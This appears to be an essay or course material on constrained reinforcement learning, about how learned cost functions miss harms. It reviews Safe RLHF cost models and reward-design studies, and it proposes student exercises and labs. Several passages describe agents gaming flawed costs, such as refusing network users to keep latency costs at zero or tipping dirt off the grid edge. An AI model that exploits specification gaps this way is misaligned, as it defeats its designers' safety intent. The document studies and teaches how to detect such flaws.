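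Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue that the cost model has a structural flaw. It learns from comparisons and from safe-or-unsafe labels, but $k$ replies give $k(k-1)/2$ comparisons and only $k$ labels. Five replies give 10 comparisons and 5 labels, while fifty give 1,225 and 50. Each comparison raises the cost of the less safe reply, even if both replies are harmless. In a constructed case with five replies, this is enough to push a reply labeled "safe" into the unsafe range. Comparisons should also lower the cost of the mildest of several harmful replies, although Pandit and colleagues don't stress this. That reply could then look safe, which is the more dangerous mistake.

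They also found that the cost model reacts to keywords. In one example, a novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the reply is that it can't be done without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith. The cost model scores this harmless reply at 0.80, well into the unsafe range.

To measure the errors, Pandit and colleagues took 1,000 replies from a Safe RLHF model and had people check the ones that either of two cost models had classified as safe. Safe RLHF's cost model classified 94 replies as safe, and people agreed on 86 of them. Pandit and colleagues' own cost model, trained only on labels, classified 786 as safe, and people agreed on 714. Safe RLHF's cost model therefore wrongly flagged at least 628 harmless replies.

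This number looks too high to take at face value, because Safe RLHF trains its policy until the cost model's average score is under the limit, yet the same cost model rejected 91% of that policy's replies. The prompts may have been much harder than the training prompts, or the cut-off may have differed. In Li and colleagues' small test with a language model, the Safe RLHF policy had an average cost of $-2.97$, well within the limit. Pandit and colleagues were also promoting a rival method, and their labels count any information potentially useful to wrongdoers as unsafe, whatever the user's intent. The keyword problem is credible, but its size is uncertain.

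Their counts also allow a rough check for cost gaming, which should make a cost model's passes less reliable on replies from a policy trained against it:

| Cost model | Wrongly passed, replies from its own policy | Wrongly passed, replies from the other policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 8 of 94 (8.5%) | 13 of 230 (5.7%) |
| Pandit and colleagues | 56 of 898 (6.2%) | 72 of 786 (9.2%) |

Only the Safe RLHF row suggests gaming, and it is based on eight replies. There is no clear sign of over-optimisation here, but the prompts came from one test set, and the penalty for moving away from the starting model limits how strongly the policy can be optimised.

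Later methods mostly change the constraint. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes several, including HC-RLHF, which replaces the limit on the average cost with a guarantee that holds with high probability, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. These are improvements because an average can hide a few terrible replies, but both methods still constrain a learned cost. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which introduced HC-RLHF, plots helpfulness against harm and uses its own trained cost model to label replies as harmful, so a harmful reply that the model misses appears on the safe side of the plot.

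### Low error on the data, high harm in use

Designers usually judge a learned cost by its error on labelled data. But a learned reward model can have low error on its training data and still permit a policy with high regret, meaning one that earns far less true reward than the best policy would. *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* examines this problem, which is often called the error-regret mismatch.

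The same thing can happen with a cost. With the scanner that missed glass, the cost function's average error on the old robot's data was small, but the new robot's true cost was far over budget.

A low average error is enough if the data cover every pair well. If the average error is $\varepsilon$ and every pair makes up at least a share $m$ of the data, the error at any single pair is at most $\varepsilon/m$, so the two totals differ by at most $\varepsilon/(m(1-\gamma))$. But with a million pairs in equal shares and $\gamma = 0.99$, keeping this bound at or below 0.5 requires $\varepsilon \le 5 \times 10^{-9}$, which a learned 0/1 cost can meet only if it makes no mistakes.

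The mismatch carries over to costs with some changes. Regret alone no longer measures the damage, because an unsafe policy can earn more than the best safe one. In Li and colleagues' Button task, the agent without the dead zone earned 9.01, while the agent with the true cost earned 8.96. Designers therefore have to measure the true violation separately. The mismatch does harm only when the reward makes the cost's blind spots worth visiting. A blind spot on the shortest route to the wards will probably do harm, unlike one in a locked storeroom.

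Designers can also choose the learned cost where they have little evidence. Setting it to 1 wherever there are few labels rules out policies that gain from staying in unfamiliar places. Baert and colleagues' method does this with its boxes until the pruning step. Anwar and colleagues prefer few constraints, which has roughly the opposite effect, because a place that nobody demonstrated stays allowed unless its reward is high enough to make the demonstrators' absence surprising. The cautious default protects people better, but it would keep the robot out of every new building.

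The most practical remedy is to keep labelling while the policy changes. Li and colleagues compared their full method with one that learned the cost only from data collected beforehand. In the Goal task, where the cost limit was 20, the true cost was 22.70 with the earlier data alone and 18.50 with small batches of new labels. Chirra and colleagues ask for labels only when a recording contains enough states that the evaluator hasn't seen before. For about 1,950 recordings, this worked better than choosing recordings at random or choosing those where the classifier was least certain. Both approaches gather labels on the states the new policy visits, but the agent has to do something harmful at least once, in a simulator or on a ward, before anyone can label it.

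### Harms the labellers do not see

New labels help only if the evaluator can recognise the harm. Chirra and colleagues replaced people with scripts that had access to the true cost, so their results are closer to a best case than to what a hospital should expect. Even a careful person would mark the robot's infectious trips as safe, because they look like its other trips.

Raters of language-model replies have a similar problem, because they see a prompt and a reply but not what the user does next. A reply that tells a patient to skip a dose may look kind and reasonable to a rater without medical training. In their language-model test, Li and colleagues used another language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to judge which replies were less harmful, and Gemini also saw only the text.

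Demonstrations can work better here than labels. Porters who learned in training to disinfect their wheels will do so on every trip, even though they never see the infections that dirty wheels cause. Disinfecting takes time, so the porters get less reward than they could, and an algorithm could infer from this that leaving with dirty wheels is forbidden, even if its designers don't know why. But this works only if the robot's state records whether the wheels are clean and the porters know about the risk.

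If neither the porters nor the raters know, the evidence will look excellent. The raters will agree with one another on every trip, and a model that copies them will get every held-out label right, because the same people made those labels with the same gap in their knowledge.

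## Exercises and course designs that expose a wrong cost function

People who share a blind spot can't find it by checking one another's labels. A teacher can get around this by writing the true cost function, hiding it until the students have committed to their own, and then comparing the two. Once students can solve a CMDP with a given cost function, a teacher could add this exercise to a standard unit on constrained reinforcement learning with one lecture and one assignment.

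### How trained people write rewards

The best evidence that students need the practice is about rewards, not costs. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues gave 30 people an hour to train an agent in a small gridworld. Every participant had done research involving reinforcement learning or had passed a class that covered it in depth, and 17 were doctoral students. The gridworld has food in one corner and water in another. At each step the agent becomes thirsty with probability 0.1, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Over 200 steps, it scores a point for each step on which it isn't hungry. Participants chose a learning algorithm, its settings, and a reward for each of the four combinations of hungry and thirsty.

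Of the participants' 30 final rewards, 25 were valid when the food and water were in neighbouring corners, but only 14 were valid when they were in opposite corners. A reward was valid if the best policy under it did as well as the best policy under the true score.

Booth and colleagues attribute these failures mainly to how participants chose reward values. Most (83%) rated how good each state was, and only 30% remarked on how rewards add up over time. One participant gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. The best policy under these rewards is to stay by the water and drink forever, even though each value looks sensible on its own. Every step by the water earns 0.3, while an agent that fetches food risks a long walk back at −1 per step.

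The same habit leads to wrong costs because a budget also limits a sum. The hospital's corridor cost is sensible for each step, but a robot gets the lowest total by speeding through.

Participants also tuned their rewards to the algorithm they were using. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid in the easy layout, 15 had earlier tried a reward that did much better than their submission with at least one of three standard algorithms. In a separate experiment, Booth and colleagues ranked 5,196 rewards by how well agents trained on them scored, once with a discount factor of 0.99 and once with 0.8. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (0.07). A cost adjusted until one trained robot behaves well may therefore work only for that training setup. Students who change a cost should retrain with a second algorithm or discount factor before they consider it fixed.

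The study covered one gridworld and one hour of work, and the true score was known, which makes the task easier than writing a cost function for a hospital. It had no untrained comparison group, so it can't show whether classes help. It does show that people with the background a course provides still make these mistakes in a world of 16 or 36 cells.

### Checks that carry over from driving rewards

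In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 published papers on reinforcement learning for driving and closely examined the rewards in 10 of them. Their simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. They could calculate this for nine of the ten rewards, and seven of those gave the crash the higher total. The cause is often simple. If each step of progress adds 1 and a crash subtracts 1, four good steps and a crash total 3, while the parked car gets 0.

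A second test finds how much risk a reward accepts. Suppose a successful trip has a total of 10, staying parked 0 and a crash −50. A car that succeeds with probability $p$ and crashes otherwise is exactly as good as a parked one when

$$10p - 50(1-p) = 0, \qquad p = \tfrac{5}{6}.$$

Under this reward, driving therefore scores higher on average than parking even if the car crashes on almost one trip in six. Even the strictest of the nine rewards allows a crash rate 2,000 times Knox and colleagues' estimate for drunk Americans aged 16 or 17. These estimates are rough, and one of the nine rewards came from a racing game, but the gap is large enough to leave plenty of room for error.

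Knox and colleagues say that their eight checks also apply to cost functions. The parked car is a poor test of a cost function, because a robot that does nothing has a cost of zero under almost any of them. Students need pairs in which both robots do something, such as one that rests against a door frame for 30 seconds and one that hits a patient once. A collision counter gives the first a cost of 30 and the second a cost of 1. A constraint can still work when the cost function ranks some behaviours wrongly, so the adapted check is whether any unacceptable behaviour fits within the budget.

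| Check on a reward | Version for a cost |
|---|---|
| Does it reward means rather than outcomes? | Which terms measure harm, and which measure behaviour that tends to lead to harm? |
| Does it rank two drives as people would? | Can a robot stay within the budget while doing something people would refuse to accept? |
| What crash rate does it accept? | How much harm per day or per kilometre does the budget allow? |
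| Do trained policies exploit a loophole? | If you edit a bad episode just enough to remove the harm, does its cost fall? |
| Does it leave out an outcome? | Which harms have no term? |
| Does it count an outcome twice? | Does one event add to the cost twice? |
| Did designers tune it by trial and error? | Did anyone change the cost or budget because the agent couldn't meet it? |
| Is the description incomplete? | Does the write-up give the cost, budget, discount factor, episode length and time step? |

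Knox and colleagues treat failing any of the first four checks as a flaw and failing any of the other four as a warning. Warnings were common in the driving papers. All eight research groups that described their design process used trial and error, and only one of the ten papers gave the full problem description.

The check on means and outcomes needs some care because sources disagree about which to specify. In his University of Texas at Austin lecture slides, *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox advises designers to specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a paper on public policy for reinforcement learning, draws almost the opposite lesson from reward hacking, that designers should be specific about how the agent is meant to reach the outcome. For costs, Knox's rule is the better default, but it fails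 where the outcome appears too late to measure. Infections are one such case, so the hospital has to put a cost on dirty wheels instead. That cost is reasonable as long as the designers record which harm it stands for.

Students who have ranked more than a few pairs can summarise the result in one number. The coefficient that Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose compares people's rankings with those of a reward:

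$$\sigma = \frac{P - Q}{\sqrt{(P+Q+X_0)(P+Q+Y_0)}}.$$

Here $P$ is the number of pairs that people and the reward put in the same order, and $Q$ is the number they put in opposite orders. $X_0$ counts pairs tied only under the reward, and $Y_0$ counts pairs tied only in people's judgement. $\sigma$ ranges from −1 to 1. Suppose a class ranks ten pairs of episodes by harm, and a collision counter orders six the same way, reverses two and ties two because it counts a scrape and a blow equally. Then $\sigma = 4/\sqrt{10 \times 8} \approx 0.45$. A high value is not enough for a cost, because a cost can rank every pair correctly and still put the budget at the wrong point in the ranking.

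### One lecture

Some courses already teach parts of this. In *Knox's* lecture, students write a reward for reaching a goal in the fewest steps. A reward of −1 per step works, but with a reward of 1 for each step towards the goal, the agent can keep collecting reward by stepping away and back forever. *Aligning Reinforcement Learning Systems with Human Intent*, by Deng and Rivera at Stanford, lists "unsafe conditions not captured by the constraints" as a drawback of constrained reinforcement learning. *Constrained and Safe RL*, one week of a 12-week course, includes a debate on whether Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of training a language model with feedback from an AI applying written principles, is a form of constrained reinforcement learning. Students have to say what the constraint is and how it is enforced. In *Homework 11* (2024) of CS3950, an introductory course on research,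 students review the study by Booth and colleagues.

The five exercises below are new proposals. Two start from Bista's textbook and one from Osei's cleaning robot. The first two exercises and the table of checks make up a lecture of about an hour.

**Exercise 1: a sensor that misses harm.** In one of Bista's exercises, students compare two policies under a cost budget of 8. The first has a return of 90 and a cost of 12, and the second has a return of 70 and a cost of 5. Students say which policy is feasible and which one ordinary reinforcement learning would prefer. Only the second is feasible, because the first exceeds the budget, but ordinary reinforcement learning prefers the first because its return is higher. The extension has three parts.

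*(a) The sensor misses a share $m$ of all harm. When is the second policy truly over budget?* If the measured cost is 5, the true cost is $5/(1-m)$, which exceeds the budget of 8 when $m$ is above 37.5%. Designers who know $m$ can fix this completely by lowering the measured budget to $8(1-m)$. At $m = 0.5$ the measured budget is 4, which correctly rules out both policies.

*(b) How could the designers estimate $m$?* Staff can write down the contacts they see for a week. If they see 40 and the sensor logged 20 of those, it misses about half, and the second policy's true cost is about 10. This estimate is reliable only if the sensor detects the contacts staff see about as often as the ones they don't. If staff and the sensor tend to miss the same contacts, the sensor misses a larger share than estimated.

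*(c) Now suppose the sensor works perfectly for the first two policies. A third policy has a return of 80 and a measured cost of 3, but it drives along a glass partition where the sensor misses two thirds of the harm. Which budget solves the problem?* No budget does. The third policy's true cost is 9, which is over the limit of 8. At a budget of 8, the second and third policies both pass, and the third has the higher return. Any budget of 5 or more admits both, and lowering it to between 3 and 5 removes the safe second policy while still admitting the unsafe third.

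Parts (a) and (c) separate two faults that students easily confuse. If a sensor misses the same share of harm everywhere, lowering the budget is enough to correct for it, but if it misses more harm in some places, the cost function itself has to be improved.

**Exercise 2: a fast network with fewer users.** One of the four cost signals in Bista's drone example is 1 whenever latency for users who need very fast connections exceeds 6 milliseconds, and 0 otherwise. *Find a harmful policy whose cost is always zero, then repair the cost.*

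Suppose nine of these users each send 100 packets a second at random times, and the drone can handle 1,000 a second on average. In the simplest queueing model, the average delay is $1/(1000 - \text{arrivals})$ seconds. With all nine connected, the delay is 10 milliseconds and the cost is 1. If the drone refuses one user, the delay is 5 milliseconds and the cost is 0. Refusing everyone also gives a cost of 0.

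The reward determines whether the agent gains from refusing users. Bista's reward adds a term for service quality and subtracts energy use and handovers, but the formula leaves out how refused users affect service quality. If that term is an average over connected users, the agent saves energy by refusing a user and isn't penalized for it.

A better cost is the share of users requesting service whom the drone either refuses or serves too slowly:

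| Policy | Original cost | Repaired cost |
|---|---|---|
| Connect all nine | 1 | 1 |
| Refuse one | 0 | 0.11 |
| Refuse all nine | 0 | 1 |

With a budget of 0.05, no policy satisfies the repaired constraint. This is the right result because the drone doesn't have the capacity to serve nine users, which wasn't apparent under the original cost.

Students should then look for ways to exploit the repaired cost. If the budget is 0.15, the drone can refuse the same user on every step, perhaps the one in a basement with the weakest signal. The average cost is 0.11 whether the drone always refuses that user or rotates refusals among users, so fairness needs a separate cost and budget for each user. Users who are out of range may also never appear as requests, so the count should start from a list of registered devices.

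### One assignment

Teachers can choose one of three labs based on how much time and computing power they have. The cleaning robot lab needs the least of both and is the best default. The others need either longer training runs or an extra class meeting.

In **Lab 1**, students train an agent on some of a task's costs and measure all of them. Safety Gym allows this because it reports costs by type. Its Goal2 task is suitable because it has costs for both hazard zones and vases. Safety-Gymnasium, a newer library, has a version called SafetyPointGoal2, one of the five tasks in the experiments of *SafeDreamer* (2023).

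Students train three agents on the same reward, each with several random seeds. One has no constraint, one has a budget only for hazards, and one has separate budgets for hazards and vases. The budgets are separate because a single budget of 25 for both would also tighten the limit on hazards, and students couldn't tell which change caused the difference. For each agent, they report the reward, the cost it trained on, and the total cost over all types. Before training, they write down what they expect to happen to the vases.

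The exercise compares vase contacts for the first agent and the second. If the hazard-only agent hits fewer vases, avoiding hazards happens to protect them in this layout. If it hits about as many, the constraint has little effect on them. If it hits more, the constraint has pushed it off the hazards and into the vases, as the scanner's budget pushed the hospital robot onto the glass-walled route. Any of these results can earn full marks, but a student who reports only the cost the agent trained on should lose marks, even if that cost is very low.

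A variant of the exercise gives the robot a faulty sensor. *safe-control-gym* (Yuan, Hall and colleagues, 2021) is a test suite that lets users specify constraints and add repeatable disturbances to measurements. If the position reading is always 0.2 metres too low and the limit is 1 metre, a robot at 1.15 metres has a reading of 0.95 metres and appears safe. Students should compute the violation once from the true position and once from the reading, and plot the two together.

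**Lab 2: one team writes the cost and another attacks it.** The teacher prepares a small gridworld hospital, a true cost $c^*$ with its limit $d^*$, and a written brief that describes the ward and includes short statements from a nurse, a patient and a cleaner. Students must be able to work out every harm in $c^*$ from the brief, otherwise they can only guess. The first team submits a cost and a budget. The second team receives these, the brief and the transitions, but not $c^*$, and submits up to three policies that stay within the budget but that it believes do harm. The teacher then reveals $c^*$ and computes the harm.

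Marks for low harm alone would reward a cost that lets the robot do nothing but sit at its dock. One rule that avoids this is

$$\text{score} = 100 \times \min\Bigl(1, \frac{\text{best reward under the team's cost}}{\text{best reward under the true cost}}\Bigr) \times \min\Bigl(1, \frac{d^*}{\text{worst harm found}}\Bigr).$$

In the earlier example with three routes to the wards, the flawed scanner cost scores 17, a rule that allows only the tunnel scores 77, the scanner cost with a budget of 1/60 scores 93, and the true cost scores 100. The attacking team is marked on the harm it found as a share of the most harm possible within the budget. The teacher can compute that maximum with the linear programme for testing conservative costs.

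The attacking team should include an empty ward at night among its test cases, as well as the crowded or complicated situations that attackers tend to look at first. In the simulated driving tests in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021), some environments that a simple measure rated as easy were the most useful for finding flaws in a reward. In one, the autonomous car crashed on a nearly empty road with only two other cars.

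The teacher also chooses the true cost, and may leave out a harm that the brief describes. Students should be able to appeal by naming such a harm, and a successful appeal should earn marks. The appeals are probably the part of the lab most like work in a real hospital, where nobody knows the true cost.

**Lab 3: Adding an exploit to the cleaning robot.** Students rebuild Osei's world and use random policies to check that the sensor's total equals the true total plus the cost. The cost counts dirt covered with a rug or still on board the robot at the end. Students then add one new action at a time. The table shows what happens to one unit of dirt under each action.

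| New action | Sensor total | True total | Cost | Sensor total = true total + cost? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put carried dirt back on an empty cell | 0 | 0 | 0 | Yes |
| Cover dirt, then lift the rug off again | 0 | 0 | 1 | No, the cost is too high |
| Tip carried dirt over the edge of the grid | 1 | 0 | 0 | No, the cost is too low |
| Take delivered dirt out of the bin and deliver it again | 1 | 2 | 0 | No, the true total is too high |

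Osei's guarantee sets a minimum for the true total when the cost is capped. Lifting the rug breaks the equation, but the guarantee still holds because the cost only overstates the problem. Tipping dirt over the edge breaks both. If a robot tips out all four units, its sensor total is 4 and its cost is 0, so under the guarantee the true total should be at least 4, but it is 0.

The bin exploit is a different kind of failure because Osei's true reward is itself a proxy. It counts deliveries, not how clean the room is, so a robot that can empty the bin can game the "true" total as well. The students' $c^*$ in other exercises can have the same fault.

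Next, students retrain the agent with the tipping action available and Osei's cost unchanged. With the multiplier fixed at 2, covering a unit of dirt yields $1 - 2 = -1$, while tipping or delivering it yields 1. No cell in the five-by-five grid is more than two steps from an edge, but the bin can be up to eight steps from the dirt, so tipping is usually quicker. An agent with 40 steps should learn to prefer it. Osei's demonstrations of honest cleaning may prevent the agent from learning to tip, so students should train with and without them, and on several layouts. A full run takes 32,000 steps with a small network, which a laptop can handle.

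Adding 1 to the cost for each unit tipped out makes the equation hold again, but the proof then needs a fourth case. Finally, each student trades worlds with a classmate, who adds another action that breaks the equation.

### A one-page record for any cost function

Whatever lab the students do, they should hand in a short record with their cost. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* offers a precedent in its proposal for documenting reinforcement learning systems. The record has five entries, filled in here for the hospital's collision counter:

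| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| The harm meant | Injuries and frights to patients, visitors and staff |
| How the cost measures it | Adds 1 for each one-second step on which the laser scanner detects contact. Known to miss glass. |
| Who checks it | A ward nurse watches 50 randomly chosen trips a month and reads every complaint. She can stop the robot. |
| What it leaves out | Falls while avoiding the robot, infections, delays at the lift, how hard a contact is |
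| What the budget permits | 25 contact steps per 1,000, which is one every 40 seconds on average, or 90 per hour of driving |

The last entry is often the most useful. A budget of 25 looks modest in a list of settings and is reasonable for comparing algorithms in a simulator, but it amounts to 90 contacts an hour, which nobody on a ward would agree to. If designers write the budget in the ward's own units, they can ask the people it affects whether it is acceptable, and those people don't need to know what a CMDP is.

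The entry on checking should name someone who didn't write the cost function and who has information from outside the cost signal. The nurse qualifies because she watches trips that the scanner has marked as safe. An engineer who reviews the scanner's log does not qualify, because the log contains only what the scanner detected.

A record also goes out of date. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* points out that reward design assumes a stable environment, and the same is true of cost design. The record should carry a date, and someone should redo it after retraining, because a new policy may visit states where nobody has checked the cost. The record can make an omission visible to the next reader, who may know something the designers didn't, but it won't reveal a harm that nobody involved has thought of.

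### Does it work, and what does it displace?

This evidence does not yet show that such teaching makes students write better costs. Booth and colleagues observed people at work but did not teach them. Muslimani and colleagues came closer by having 11 practitioners choose among rewards in the same food-and-water world, with and without the coefficient. With it, the rate at which they picked a reward that trained a good agent rose by 41%, their reported mental workload fell by a factor of 1.5, and 82% of them preferred having it. These results are encouraging for giving students such a tool, but the sample is tiny, and the study measured how much the coefficient helped people while they were choosing and did not test whether they learned anything lasting.

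A teacher could test whether the lab helps by giving it to half of a class before a design task and to the other half afterwards. If 47% of untaught students wrote a valid cost, as with the rewards in Booth and colleagues' hard layout, and the lab raised this to 70%, the test would need about 70 students in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Most courses would have to pool results over several years.

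The strongest objection to adding a lecture is that it takes time from other topics. *Constrained and Safe RL* covers CMDPs, Lagrangian methods, CPO, safety filters, safe exploration and the safety of RLHF in one week's lecture. A second lecture would double that time, so something else would have to be cut. The derivation of CPO's bound is a good candidate, since the bound is too loose to use at typical settings and students who need the derivation can read it. Teachers who don't have time for another lecture could still set Exercise 1, which takes about ten minutes and needs only division.

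Another objection, which has some force, is that these exercises are toys. A student who finds a flaw the teacher planted has learned to look for planted flaws. In a hospital the hard part is knowing that wheels spread infection, and no gridworld teaches that. But a class can know the true cost function, and see exactly how far off its own was, only in a toy problem. Booth and colleagues' participants also failed in a toy problem, so the skill isn't trivial even there. Teachers can partly make up for what toy problems leave out by having each student fill in the record for a machine in a place they know, after talking to someone who works there.

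The last worry is that beginners, who are still learning what a cost is, will be confused to hear that it may be wrong. Students should first solve a CMDP whose cost is correct and see the constraint work, or they may conclude that constraints are useless. Introducing $c$ and $c^*$ as separate symbols should then remove more confusion than it adds, because students who have only one symbol tend to assume that a robot is safe whenever it satisfies the constraint. Teachers should also admit that they have no reliable recipe for writing a good cost, just as Knox tells his students that there are no best practices yet for designing aligned rewards.
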